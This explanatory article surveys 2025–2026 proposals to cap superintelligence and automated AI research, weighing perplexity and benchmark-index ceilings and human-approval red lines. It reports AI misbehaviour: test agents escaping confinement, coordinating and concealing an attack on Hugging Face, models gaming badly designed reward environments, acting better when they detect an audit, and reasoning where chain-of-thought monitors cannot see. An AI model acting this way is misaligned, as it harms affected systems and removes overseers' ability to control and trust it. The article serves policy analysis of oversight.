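# Limiting superintelligence and automated AI research while leaving other AI free

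## What a narrow limit is and why it has been proposed

A narrow limit on artificial intelligence restricts the most dangerous steps in AI development and leaves other AI development and use free. Its supporters usually want to restrict the building of superintelligence, which is AI that greatly exceeds the best humans at nearly all mental tasks. They usually also want to restrict letting AI systems take over the research that produces better AI. Under such a limit, a company could still sell chatbots, coding assistants and tools for medicine or science, and could still improve them up to a point.

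The idea drew wide support in 2025 and 2026. Scientists and public figures called for restraint first, then employees of the leading AI companies, then the heads of those companies. They did not all ask for the same thing, and much of the argument depends on the differences.

### What the words mean

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose models at a given time, and the work of building them. A rule written for "frontier AI" therefore covers different systems from one year to the next. In March 2023, the most capable model was OpenAI's GPT-4, which has long since been surpassed.

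People who use the word "superintelligence" disagree about how capable an AI must be to qualify. *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (Hardin, 2026), written for the nonprofit Future of Life Institute, defines it as AI that can outperform "all humans at most cognitive tasks". Bloomberg's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025), covering the same campaign, describes it as AI "vastly more capable than humans". A system slightly better than the best specialists at just over half of all cognitive tasks would meet the institute's definition but fall well short of Bloomberg's. A developer could also reach "most cognitive tasks" one task at a time, with no obvious moment when its system crossed the threshold.

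Another question is whether to assess copies of a system separately or together. In *The Adolescence of Technology*, Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, describes a "powerful AI" that its owner can run as millions of copies, each working at roughly 10 to 100 times human speed. A million fast copies of an expert might achieve what no single expert could, but a test of one copy would show only expert-level ability.

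Automated AI research means AI systems designing, running and interpreting the experiments that produce better AI. Anthropic's June 2026 report *When AI builds itself* divides the building of a frontier model into engineering (writing the code, overseeing the training) and research (deciding which experiments to run and what to make of the results). By May 2026, Claude was writing more than 80% of the code that Anthropic added to its codebase. People still chose which problems to work on and which results to trust. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wrote that AI doing AI research will determine the pace of progress within a few years, according to Gizmodo.

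Recursive self-improvement is the loop that could follow, in which AI builds better AI, which then builds better AI faster. This term is also used loosely. In June Anthropic reserved it for a system that designs and develops its own successor fully autonomously, and wrote that "we are not there yet". Three months later Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, used it for something already starting across the industry. Both statements can be true, because the June report describes an end point and the September essay describes a matter of degree. The choice of definition greatly changes what a limit would cover, since a ban on *full* recursive self-improvement, with no human doing a necessary part, would forbid something nobody yet has, while a ban on the looser kind would forbid much of what the leading companies now do every day.

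### Three policies

One option is to set no limit on how capable AI may become or how fast, though governments might still punish particular harms. Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, comes close to this position. Semafor reported on an article in which he argued that superintelligence should not be "restricted to a few institutions". The former Trump official David Sacks objects to limits for a different reason. According to *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026), he was among the technology figures arguing that a slowdown lets less scrupulous adversaries catch up.

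The other end of the range is a halt to all frontier development. Senator Bernie Sanders has pushed for a pause and for making the most advanced AI illegal. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, gives the argument for stopping through the analogy of a driver doing 90 kilometres an hour in thick fog, somewhere near the Grand Canyon. Slowing to 50 does not remove the danger, because the driver doesn't know where the edge is. This uncertainty is a serious problem for any narrow limit, because drawing a line just short of the dangerous point requires knowing roughly where that point is.

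A narrow limit falls between the two. It may prohibit superintelligence until certain conditions hold, or cap measured ability, as OpenAI's leaders proposed in November 2026. It may also restrict how far or how fast AI can do AI research. Pacing, the word that dominated the debate in 2026, means slowing the growth of capability without stopping it, and only partly overlaps with narrow limits. Amodei writes that it "does not mean halting model training or technical progress". A general slowdown of frontier models would also hold back ordinary commercial products, so it is not strictly narrow. A speed limit on self-improvement is closer. The September essay presented it as a possible agreement between governments. In November, Amodei (2026) made it one of five principles for frontier AI legislation in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, while calling a stop or pause to AI development "both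 infeasible and undesirable".

### The case for the middle option, and two doubts

The main argument for a narrow limit is that it targets the step people fear most, which is AI models building their successors. Present models sometimes behave in ways their developers did not intend, a failure that researchers call misalignment. People can still find such faults between one model and the next, but if models build their successors, the faults may compound. *Why Anthropic Is Sounding the Alarm on the Next Generation of AI* (Goldstein, 2026) quotes Anthropic's warning that these faults could grow "more frequent but less understood until we lose control".

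Supporters also expect the limit to sacrifice less than a halt would. The essay *Slowing Down the Race to Superintelligence* argues that enterprises are years away from absorbing what current models can already do, so each further advance brings its maker less. In a passage quoted in ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026), Amodei writes that going from "extremely fast" to "only somewhat fast" gives up relatively little advantage. Neither argument settles how much the limit would sacrifice, which depends on whether AI below the limit can still provide major benefits. Amodei hopes, for example, that AI will cure most major diseases within five to ten years.

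Supporters also hope that a narrow limit will be easier to agree on than a halt. There is some domestic evidence for this. The signatories of the 2025 statement on superintelligence included Steve Bannon, Susan Rice and Geoffrey Hinton, who agree on little else. In a US poll that Hardin reports, 64% said that nobody should develop superintelligence until scientists agree it is safe and controllable, and only 5% backed unregulated development, though the Future of Life Institute, which released the poll, was campaigning for the prohibition. There is less evidence that states would agree with each other. Amodei compares a speed limit to Cold War treaties that capped missiles and left each side its deterrent. But ABC News reports that he considers a ban on plainly dangerous uses, such as making biological weapons, the most feasible agreement, shared testing before release harder, and a speed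 limit on self-improvement harder still.

One doubt about a narrow limit is whether rivals could tell that the others are keeping to it. Anthropic concedes, in a passage that Goldstein quotes, that "training runs are far easier to conceal than missile silos" and that the incentive to cheat quietly is enormous, since whoever carries on while others pause could take the lead. Breaches would be harder to detect under a narrow limit than under a halt. If all frontier training were illegal, a huge data centre running a training job would be evidence of a breach. Under a narrow limit, the same data centre could lawfully train and run commercial models, so an inspector would have to find out what the chips were being used for.

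The other doubt is about the economic race. A narrow limit sacrifices little because it deliberately lets that race continue. But the companies and states in it still have a strong incentive to develop AI as close to the limit as they can, and if the agreement collapses, whoever is closest gains most. Martin's *Why AI's Biggest Rivals Are Suddenly Calling for Restraint* describes the companies' position as a kind of prisoner's dilemma, in which neither Anthropic nor OpenAI wants to slow down without assurance that the other won't exploit it. In September 2026, both were preparing to go public at valuations above a trillion dollars, though OpenAI had just postponed its offering. Shares in AI companies fell in the week after their leaders called for a slowdown.

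### From the pause letter to the staff letter

The best-known early call for restraint was the Future of Life Institute's *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), an open letter that gathered more than 31,000 signatures. It called on all laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months, publicly and verifiably, and on governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories could not arrange this quickly. It did not call for a halt to AI development in general, and the institute's *FAQs about FLI’s Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023) added that systems already on the market could stay there. The pause would therefore have restricted only the few companies at the frontier.

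No major AI company heeded it. Its most prominent signatory, Elon Musk, was quietly founding an AI company at the time, according to Fortune (2025). Amodei now argues that the idea came too early because nobody would have known what to do with the extra time. He says the models of 2023 could not act coherently in the world or deceive anyone effectively, so studying them for alignment was like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. In his view, current models do show the faults that researchers need to understand, and an extra year or two would be well spent.

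In October 2025 the institute launched the Statement on Superintelligence, which has since passed 134,000 signatures. The 2023 letter aimed at the next round of training and set a six-month term, while the statement calls for a prohibition on a kind of AI that does not yet exist. The prohibition would last until there is "broad scientific consensus that it will be done safely and controllably" and also "strong public buy-in". The computer scientist Stuart Russell, who signed, told the institute that this was "not a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense" but a demand for adequate safety measures. That reading fits the first condition better than the second, since the public could refuse a technology that scientists thought safe. Max Tegmark, the institute's president, wrote to the heads of the major US developers without expecting them to sign. According to Fortune, Tegmark told reporters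 that these executives were stuck in a race to the bottom and that the aim was to stigmatise the race until the US government stepped in.

On 28 July 2026, employees of frontier AI companies made a related case in a statement called "Pacing the Frontier". thezvi, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, reprints the text and counts 1,224 signatories, including Amodei, Pachocki and Meta's chief scientist, Shengjia Zhao. A little under half worked at Anthropic. The signatories warned that automated research might push capability beyond anyone's ability to understand or control it. They wanted the US government to support an international effort to build the technical and governance tools for pacing "automated AI development". They did not ask anyone to slow down yet. As Nolan (2026) stresses in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, the tools are for use if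 a slowdown ever becomes necessary.

That modesty allowed OpenAI and Anthropic to endorse the statement as companies, but it also drew criticism. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which has drafted an international agreement to restrict training and research, thought the text understated a risk of extinction and put false hope in "security measures". The AI Futures Project, a nonprofit research group, disputes the premise that the tools are missing, at least within one country. Its *How to pace the US frontier* argues that the US government could require American companies to pace development today with almost no preparation, and that more preparation would mainly make the policy cheaper and more effective.

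### The Hugging Face incident and the September calls

About a week before the staff letter, the public learned that AI agents OpenAI was testing had broken out of their confined environment and attacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. The Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026) describes an investigation by the evaluation group METR, which found that roughly 700 agents took part over six days. The damage was small, but the attack changed opinion because nobody had told the agents to do it, they worked together and concealed what they were doing, and a leading developer had lost control of its own system. Altman called it the first security incident to be "felt very viscerally", and OpenAI stopped training the model. Amodei argued that a more capable, equally misaligned swarm might be able to take over the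 entire internet within 6 to 12 months, and reported that milder incidents had happened elsewhere, including at Anthropic.

The incident is awkward evidence for a narrow limit because the agents were not superintelligent and were not building their successors. It shows that developers can lose control of models well below either threshold, which supports stricter testing and containment of ordinary frontier models at least as strongly as it supports a limit on more capable ones.

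Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier* on 12 September 2026, giving the incident as one of two reasons for a change of mind. The other was that AI had been advancing drastically faster since roughly that summer, mainly because AI was helping to build the next generation of AI. The essay sets out three steps:

1. **Embedded evaluators.** Each frontier company gives a team of outside assessors continuing, employee-like access, so that they can check its safety practices and its training processes as well as its finished models. Anthropic committed itself to this step at once.
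2. **Democratic coordination.** Companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. Some of this is legally difficult and needs government support.
3. **Global coordination.** The United States and other democracies seek agreements with authoritarian governments, so far as they can verify compliance.

Within nine hours, the heads of rival companies had publicly backed the essay. According to Berkowitz, Musk did so after an hour ("Dario is right"), Altman at half past twelve, and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind in the evening, with the reservation that "the details need working through". They had not agreed on what "slow" meant. Amodei also argued that in the second step American companies can slow down only by as much as they lead China, because beyond that point Chinese projects that have not slowed will pull ahead.

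Critics doubted the motive as well as the plan. Sacks dared the companies to slow down without waiting for the government, and wrote that if they did not, their calls for a slowdown were a bid for regulatory capture, meaning rules shaped to suit the firms they govern. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agreed that a commercial race makes the risks worse but objected to letting the industry police itself, and noted that Amodei's company was winning that race when the essay appeared. The leading company does have something to gain from a rule that stops everyone from advancing. But this objection is about who should set and enforce a limit, and it doesn't settle whether there should be one.

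### What a limit can act on

All these proposals need something definite to restrict. The three candidates are the model's ability, the research process, and the inputs.

A limit on ability caps how capable a model may be. The Statement on Superintelligence and OpenAI's proposed ceiling are examples. Such a limit directly addresses what people fear, but developers find out what a model can do by training and testing it, so a model that exceeds the limit already exists by the time they find out.

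A limit on process restricts how people and machines make the next model, regardless of how that model scores. *Bare Minimum Mitigations for Autonomous AI Development* (2025) starts from the principle that AI should not improve itself or other AI "without explicit human approval and assistance", but concedes that the criteria for meaningful approval remain unclear. For example, an engineer who clicks "accept" on a thousand changes an hour has approved them in some sense, but can't have reviewed each one carefully. Amodei's speed limit on self-improvement is also a limit on process. Such a rule could catch a self-improvement loop before it produces anything dangerous, but enforcing it requires someone to monitor what happens inside a company.

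Inputs are the chips, electricity and data centres that AI development consumes. *Slowing Down the Race to Superintelligence* proposes that the United States and China cap how many gigawatts of new data centres each may build. It argues that these sites are visible from space and that AI self-improvement depends on adding massive capacity. Outsiders can check such a cap far more easily than a model's ability or a laboratory's working habits. But the same data centres also serve ordinary customers, so the limit becomes less narrow as the cap tightens.

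## Limits on how capable a model may be

On 30 November 2026 Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, published OpenAI's proposal for an industry-wide capability ceiling, a level of measured ability that developers agree not to pass until certain conditions hold. *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026) reports that they want AI laboratories to agree on limits to how capable superintelligence may be relative to people. The limits could loosen as safety methods improve and people's own abilities grow. Before passing each threshold, a developer would have to show that it had enough safeguards. The first threshold would depend on whether people can still monitor what the models do.

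Altman and Brockman left it to society to decide how far superintelligence should exceed human intelligence. They did not say what the first limit should be, who would check that laboratories kept to it, or what would happen to a laboratory that broke it. They did suggest perplexity as the unit of measurement. Perplexity is a score of how well a model predicts text, and they called it their "closest approximation of model IQ". Laboratories can't keep to a common limit unless they agree on when a model has reached it, and most of the argument since then has been about this unit.

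### What the measure is

Developers build a frontier model in two stages. In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next piece of text across an enormous collection of documents. In post-training, the developer turns this raw predictor into a useful assistant or agent, largely through reinforcement learning (RL), which rewards the model for succeeding at tasks. Pretraining loss measures how well the model predicts text at the end of the first stage. For a test text of N tokens (words or parts of words) that the model has not seen before, the loss is

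L = −(1/N) Σ log p(next token)

Here p is the probability that the model gave to the token that came next, and the sum runs over all N tokens. Perplexity is exp(L), as gentic.news' *Perplexity* also defines it. Lower is better for both. A model that always gave the right token a probability of one half would have a loss of 0.69 and a perplexity of 2, which is the uncertainty of a choice between two equally likely options. A perfect predictor would have a loss of 0 and a perplexity of 1.

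*OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports "perplexity scores" for OpenAI's models that fall from about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 to under 0.8 for the newest. Perplexity cannot be below 1, so these must be values of L. METR's *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026) labels them as log-perplexity. GPT-6.2 Astra, OpenAI's best released model, scored 0.761, and a model that OpenAI had not released by November scored 0.732, according to *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), from the Chinese technology outlet 机器之心. If OpenAI used natural logarithms, the perplexities are about 2.69 for GPT-3.5, 2.14 for GPT-6.2 Astra and 2.08 for the unreleased model, which means the typical probability given to the right token rose from 37% to 47% and then 48%.

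Those steps look small, but most of the movement is recent. Cotra and Denain fitted two straight lines to OpenAI's figures, leaving out the unreleased model. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026, and seven times as fast, by about 0.156 a year, after February 2026.

### Why OpenAI's chief scientist favours it

In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, Pachocki (2026) starts from the claim that a model's intelligence comes from one simple process, training it to predict or compress a very large body of data, and that the many techniques of modern AI mostly harness that intelligence. Prediction and compression are equivalent because a model that predicts a text better needs fewer bits to store it. A model can predict the next line of a mathematical proof much better if it can follow the proof, so a falling loss (the model's prediction error) should reflect a growing range of abilities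 without anyone having to list them.

This gives loss some advantages over benchmarks, which are fixed sets of test questions. A benchmark stops being informative once models answer nearly everything correctly, while loss can keep falling. Loss can also signal abilities that nobody has thought to test. And a developer can measure it before reinforcement learning begins, which partly answers the objection that a limit on ability only catches a model that already exists. The model would still exist, but only as a text predictor that nobody had yet trained to pursue goals or operate a computer.

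Pachocki's proposal also has a more specific justification, which does not depend on loss being a good measure of intelligence in general. OpenAI checks how its models behave mainly by reading their chain of thought, the reasoning they write out before acting. In September, Pachocki (2026) warned in *An Alien Mind* that this check was becoming less reliable, partly because models with better pretraining were becoming much smarter even without writing out any reasoning. If so, a lower loss means that a model can do more of its thinking where no monitor can read it. Developers would promise to stay below the common limits until they understood their models better and had better tools for watching them, such as a successor to chain-of-thought monitoring.

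METR's Ajeya Cotra called perplexity a natural metric to build limits around. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (thezvi, 2026) quotes another METR employee who doubted that it was exactly right for pacing. That employee still thought it much better than a cap on computing power alone, because developers keep finding ways to get more from the same computation.

A common limit needs a common scale, and there isn't one yet. OpenAI tested its models on text from its own codebase. Anthropic's published losses run from 0.313 for Claude 1, in March 2023, to 0.225 for its best internal model of November 2026. Faisal (2026) notes in *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* that the two companies used different data and units, so only the shapes of their curves can be compared. If both agreed to a capability limit set at a loss of 0.7, each on its own scale, OpenAI would be just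 short of it and Anthropic would have crossed it with its first model.

Comparing loss per token can be misleading even within one company, because its models may split text into tokens differently. A model with longer tokens has more to guess each time, so it can have a higher loss per token without being a worse predictor. thezvi mentions a concern that OpenAI's chart does not correct for such a change between GPT-4 and GPT-4o. The philosopher Toby Ord suspected that the curve's shape was an artefact of measurement. thezvi doubts this, but OpenAI admits that its test set is small.

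These problems look solvable. Researchers can adjust for the choice of tokens, and a neutral body could choose the test text. That body would have to keep the text secret, because a developer that had seen the text could train a model to predict it badly.

### Models with the same loss and different abilities

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied to Pachocki on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). He praised OpenAI for publishing its data, released Anthropic's own loss curve in return, and agreed that the industry must avoid recursive self-improvement without human oversight. He considers loss an excellent research tool, useful for example in forecasting how strong a model will be after pretraining, but a poor basis for a limit. The two disagree about how much a limit should rely on loss, but they are closer than some headlines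 suggested, since Pachocki had asked for limits based on "perplexity and other measurements".

Kaplan's most damaging evidence concerns post-training. Loss is measured before reinforcement learning, so it doesn't measure what reinforcement learning adds. To show how much that is, he compares loss with scores on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines many benchmarks into one number. The values here come from 机器之心's report.

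| Model | Pretraining loss (each company's own scale) | Score on Anthropic's version of the ECI |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.279 | 130 |
| Claude 3.6 Sonnet | 0.279 | 132.9 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.279 | 140.5 |

GPT-4o, o1 and o3 have almost the same loss, yet o3's capability score is 22 points higher than GPT-4o's. The difference came from post-training, in which OpenAI used reinforcement learning to teach o1 and o3 to reason at length before answering. GPT-4.5 has a clearly lower loss than o3 but also a clearly lower capability score. A cap set at a loss of 0.89 would therefore have blocked GPT-4.5 and allowed o3, the more capable model.

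Anthropic tested its own models in their best internal set-up and OpenAI's in their public one, so the scores don't reliably show how the two companies compare. Comparisons among OpenAI's own models are unaffected, and Epoch AI, the research group that created the index, has published similar scores of about 143 for o1 and 147 for o3.

Newer models have the same problem. Between Claude Fable 5 and Fable 5.1, both released in the summer of 2026, loss fell only from 0.250 to 0.248 while the capability score rose from 169.9 to 174.6. An internal Anthropic model from August had a lower loss than Claude Opus 5.5 (0.238 against 0.243) but also a slightly lower capability score (175.8 against 177.4).

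For years, ability rose while loss barely moved. 机器之心 reports METR's finding that the fall in OpenAI's loss has accelerated sharply since early 2026, without a comparable acceleration on the ECI. Anyone who set a ceiling in units of loss would therefore have to guess what level of ability it represented, and the guess would go out of date.

### How much progress would continue under a cap

If loss doesn't capture what post-training adds, a cap on loss would slow progress without stopping it. Ivanov's *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%* tries to estimate how much progress would slow, using open-weight models, which anyone can download and measure. The sample was 19 reasoning models released between January 2025 and July 2026, with 8 billion to about a trillion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). Ivanov measured the loss of each underlying pretrained model,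 corrected for differences in tokens, and fitted a linear formula that predicts a reasoning model's ECI score from that loss and the reasoning model's release date. The formula accounts for 90% of the variation in scores.

The coefficient on release date shows that models improved by 6.9 ECI points a year when loss stayed the same. The best open-weight models as a group improved by 13.3 points a year. The first figure is 52% of the second, with a 95% confidence interval of 35% to 75%. The result was nearly the same whether Ivanov measured loss on web text, code or a miscellaneous mixture. This partly answers another of Ord's criticisms, that OpenAI's use of code distorts its curve because developers now train their models more heavily on code.

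Epoch AI finds that the frontier has risen by 14 ECI points a year since the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024. If the 52% carried over to the frontier, gains of about 7 points a year (0.52 × 14 = 7.3) would continue under a cap on loss, so progress that now takes a year would take nearly two. The confidence interval implies a range of about 5 to 10.5 points a year. Epoch AI finds that models without reasoning training improved by only 6 points a year, which also suggests that methods beyond pretraining account for much of the recent gains.

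The estimate may not carry over, because nobody was under a cap when these models came out. With one in force, developers would move money, chips and researchers from pretraining to post-training, and to letting models think for longer on each problem, so more than half of the progress might survive. Ivanov therefore treats a halving as the most that a cap could achieve, if the result transfers at all. OpenAI's history suggests that even more would survive. thezvi points out that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, released almost three years apart, have nearly the same loss. If OpenAI had accepted a limit in 2023 just below GPT-4's loss, it would have lost GPT-4.5 and very little else until 2026.

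However, post-training may yield smaller gains if the pretrained model never improves. Ivanov's formula assumes a steady yearly gain at any level of loss, and the data cannot show whether that would hold after several years with pretraining frozen. Developers of open-weight models can also train them on the outputs of stronger closed models, which raises their scores without lowering the loss of the pretrained model. Companies at the frontier have no stronger models to train on. Pretraining has also improved much faster in 2026 than in the years that most of the sample comes from, so a cap might slow progress more now than it would have then.

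On any of these readings, a fixed cap on loss slows the growth of capability but does not stop it. That may suit people who want a narrow limit that protects ordinary commerce, since products would keep improving, and Ivanov allows that halving the pace may even be the right amount of slowing. It does not satisfy the Statement on Superintelligence, because a model that gains 7 points a year will eventually reach the highest level of ability its pretraining allows, and nobody knows how high that is.

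### Gaming, and the push toward reinforcement learning

Kaplan also objects that a developer could raise its model's measured loss without making its product worse. Ivanov gives the extreme case of a model that never outputs the letter Z. It gives zero probability to any token containing that letter. The logarithm of zero is minus infinity, so one Z in the test text makes the model's loss infinite, however capable it is otherwise. Kaplan's examples, as 机器之心 relays them, are more realistic. A developer could change how it lowers the learning rate (the size of each adjustment to the model) near the end of pretraining. It could add other training goals alongside prediction, or switch to a method such as text diffusion, which doesn't train on next-token prediction in the usual way. It could also let the format of the test text drift from the format the model was trained on. Each of these can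 raise the measured loss and leave the model just as strong after reinforcement learning.

A company could do any of this without deliberately cheating, because once a number becomes a limit, companies tend to favour design choices that keep them within it. Customers and staff never use the raw pretrained model, so a worse loss does the company almost no harm. Understating a finished model's score on the ECI is harder, because the company must either make the product worse and lose business, or lie about the results, which an auditor is more likely to catch. An auditor might also be able to undo some of the tricks with loss by training the pretrained model a little more on ordinary text before measuring it. A model that had merely learned to avoid the letter Z, for example, would soon start using it again. A change as basic as text diffusion would be harder to correct for.

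Kaplan's remaining objection is that a cap on pretraining could make AI more dangerous. Laboratories that could not build better pretrained models would take smaller, cheaper ones and apply much more reinforcement learning. They might even move next-token prediction into the reinforcement learning stage, where it would not count toward the cap. Anthropic runs thousands of reinforcement learning environments, simulated tasks in which a model earns rewards. If the reward in even one of them is badly designed, intensive training can teach the model to maximize its score instead of doing what the designers intended. Kaplan connects some recently reported alignment incidents with such faulty environments.

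As evidence, Kaplan cites an automated audit of four Claude models that went through post-training together. Lower scores mean less misaligned behaviour. Haiku 5.5, the smallest model, scored 3.19, Sonnet 5.5 scored 3.10, Opus 5.5 scored 2.79, and Fable 5.2, the strongest, scored 2.67. He interprets the results to mean that a model with better pretraining generalises better from its alignment training. He calls this preliminary, partly because Fable 5.2 also showed the most awareness that it was being tested, and a model that recognises an audit may behave better during it. The audit also supports the worry only indirectly, because it compared models of different strength. A better test of a cap's effect would compare two equally capable models, one with strong pretraining and light reinforcement learning, the other with weak pretraining and heavy reinforcement learning.

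OpenAI has the opposite worry, and Kaplan grants much of it. He accepts that models can do more tasks without a chain of thought as loss falls, that GPT-6 Astra's chain of thought has become somewhat less legible, and that Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.1 is better than earlier models at controlling its own chain of thought on request. He answers that the models developers use as monitors will also improve with pretraining. It is unclear whether they will improve enough, and the choice between the two policies depends heavily on this. The case for capping pretraining is strong if hidden reasoning is the larger danger, even though loss is a poor measure of overall ability. But a cap also pushes developers toward badly aimed reinforcement learning, which could be the larger danger instead.

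### Kaplan's alternative, and the ECI as a yardstick

Kaplan would keep pretraining loss as an early warning and add three other kinds of measurement. The first is an index of general ability taken after post-training, such as the ECI, the second is a set of tests of whether a model can evade the systems that monitor it, and the third is a record of how much AI is speeding up AI research and how much of the work people still do. Embedded evaluators, whom both companies have promised to admit, would test unreleased models. He also supports Amodei's idea of a cooling-off period, in which a laboratory would wait some days before using a newly trained model in its own AI research.

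The emphasis on unreleased models is well founded, because a ceiling that applied only on release would miss Anthropic's most capable model. Anthropic's internal model of November scored 186.3 on the company's index, against 179.4 for Fable 5.2, its best public model. Kaplan's argument that understating a capability score is expensive is also weaker for internal models, because customers don't compare them with rivals. A laboratory could use such a model at full strength while reporting a lower score, and only insiders would be in a position to notice the lie.

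The ECI has the advantage of measuring the finished model, including everything added by post-training. The online reference entry *Epoch AI* explains that the ECI uses item response theory, a method also used in many school examinations. The method assigns each benchmark a difficulty and each model an ability, choosing the values that best fit all the results. Two models that have never been tested on the same benchmark can then be placed on the same scale, if enough other models link the benchmarks they were tested on.

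A benchmark index works less well as a legal limit than as a way of following a trend. The score depends on which benchmarks are included, and as models master the old ones, somebody has to choose harder ones, which affects how quickly later scores rise. Anthropic's index already draws mostly on benchmarks that outsiders cannot see, and it overlaps too little with public data for its scores to convert directly into Epoch AI's. A ceiling of 190 would therefore mean different things on Anthropic's index and the public one. The score is also available only after post-training, which is why Kaplan keeps loss in the set of measures despite his objections to it.

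### Whether one scale can locate "superhuman"

OpenAI wants to limit superintelligence relative to people, but neither the ECI, which ranks models by the tests they pass, nor perplexity has a point that marks the best human. Experience gives little help in deciding where to put one on the perplexity scale. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long advocated halting frontier AI, said of OpenAI's chart that "not one soul upon the Earth predicted which capabilities would fall where".

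A deeper difficulty is that AI systems are much better at some things than at others. Pachocki himself wrote in September that machine intelligence is "not directly comparable to human intelligence", and that an AI could be very useful or very dangerous if it surpassed enough human abilities, even if it didn't surpass them all. He also observed that current methods improve easily measured abilities faster than those that are hard to measure. An index built from benchmarks will mostly measure the first kind, so it could rise a lot while a model's judgement, for example, hardly improved.

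A ceiling on overall score would treat two models with the same score alike, even if one is moderately good at everything and the other is far better than any human at breaking into computers but mediocre at the rest. The second is plainly more dangerous. Changing the definition of "superhuman" does not solve this problem. If exceeding people at *any* important task is enough, models may already have passed the ceiling, since Pachocki describes present models as becoming superhuman at breaking in and out of computer systems. If the rule requires superiority at *every* task, a model with one lasting weakness could take over most human work, or most of a laboratory's research, and still be legal. A rule about "most" tasks would have to specify which tasks count and how much weight each gets, which would turn it into a list of separate abilities with a threshold for each. Negotiators would find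 such a list harder to agree on than one number, but it could strictly limit hacking or evading monitors without restricting translation or accounting.

OpenAI's first threshold is whether humans can still monitor a model, which depends on both the model and the monitoring tools. Testing this doesn't require measuring intelligence or comparing the model with people. A model could fail the test while still being worse than people at much of what they do.

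## Limits on AI doing AI research

Some limits govern how people and machines make the next model, regardless of how capable the current one is. The best-known example comes from a March 2024 meeting of Chinese and Western scientists in Beijing, part of the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS). IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence* (2024) lists five lines that AI should never cross, including carrying out serious cyberattacks autonomously and helping people design weapons of mass destruction. The line on AI research forbids any AI to "copy or improve itself without explicit human approval and assistance". It covers both exact copies and new AI systems "of similar or greater abilities", so an AI would also cross it by designing a different but equally capable model.

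The scientists wanted developers to prove that their systems would not cross these lines, and wanted governments to register models and training runs above certain thresholds. They did not define "approval" or "assistance", and both words have since become harder to apply.

### Approval and assistance

A person could approve a code change, an experiment, a training run or the use of a finished model. A company starts few large training runs, so its leaders can consider each one carefully, but by then AI may have done nearly all the design work. People would stay closer to that work if they approved every small change, but they might not keep up. At Anthropic, the typical engineer merged eight times as much code a day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, and human review became a bottleneck. A Claude model now checks proposed changes for bugs and security flaws before they are merged.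 An engineer who approves a change because Claude found nothing wrong has explicitly approved it, but has relied mostly on Claude's judgement.

A separate condition is that AI only assist with research, so that people must do some of the work as well as consent to it. An experiment that Anthropic published in April 2026 shows how small the human part can become. Researchers gave a group of Claude agents an open problem in AI safety: whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one. They scored each attempt by how much it closed the gap between the weak supervisor's performance and that of the strong model trained on correct answers. Two human researchers closed about 23% in roughly a week. The agents closed 97%, using 800 hours of combined working time and about $18,000 of computing. People chose the problem and wrote the scoring rules, but the agents designed every experiment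 themselves.

The result did not transfer cleanly to full-scale models, so it does not show that agents can improve a frontier model in this way. But it does show that a definition of assistance would have to specify which parts of the research people must do. If they only have to choose the problem, a company could automate everything after that and still comply with the Beijing red line. If they must also design experiments, the red line would prohibit a way of working that already succeeds on some problems.

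### Safeguards in place of a ban

Twenty experts from industry, universities, civil society and government held a two-day workshop in 2025 on how to make the red line usable. The resulting paper, *Bare Minimum Mitigations for Autonomous AI Development*, sets out two thresholds and four safeguards that developers should have in place before reaching those thresholds.

The paper's lower threshold is the point at which AI agents automate most of a laboratory's research and engineering. A laboratory has reached it if losing its agents would reduce productivity more than laying off half its software engineers and researchers. If half the staff produce half the output, a laboratory reaches the threshold once its agents more than double the staff's output. Anthropic polled 130 of its research staff in March 2026, and their median estimate was that they produced about four times as much with its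 model Mythos Preview as they would have without AI. The company thinks the true figure was somewhat lower, but any figure above two would put it past the threshold.

Agents reach the higher threshold when they can quickly bring AI to catastrophic capabilities, meaning the ability to disrupt key government institutions or kill tens of millions of people. "Quickly" means within about a year, using less than 100 times the computing power that leading developers use for training. The agents must also need no more help than "a handful of people with generic technical skills" could give, whereas the Beijing statement does not specify how much assistance counts.

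The paper asks for two safeguards before the lower threshold and two before the higher one:

1. **Understanding.** Developers know and understand the safety-critical details of how they train and test their systems, even when agents do that work.
2. **Detection.** They can tell when an internal agent seriously misuses computing power, for example by starting an unauthorised training run.
3. **Disclosure.** They quickly tell their home government about any potentially catastrophic risk that comes from AI-accelerated research.
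4. **Security.** They can stop both outsiders and AI systems from stealing or copying out their critical software.

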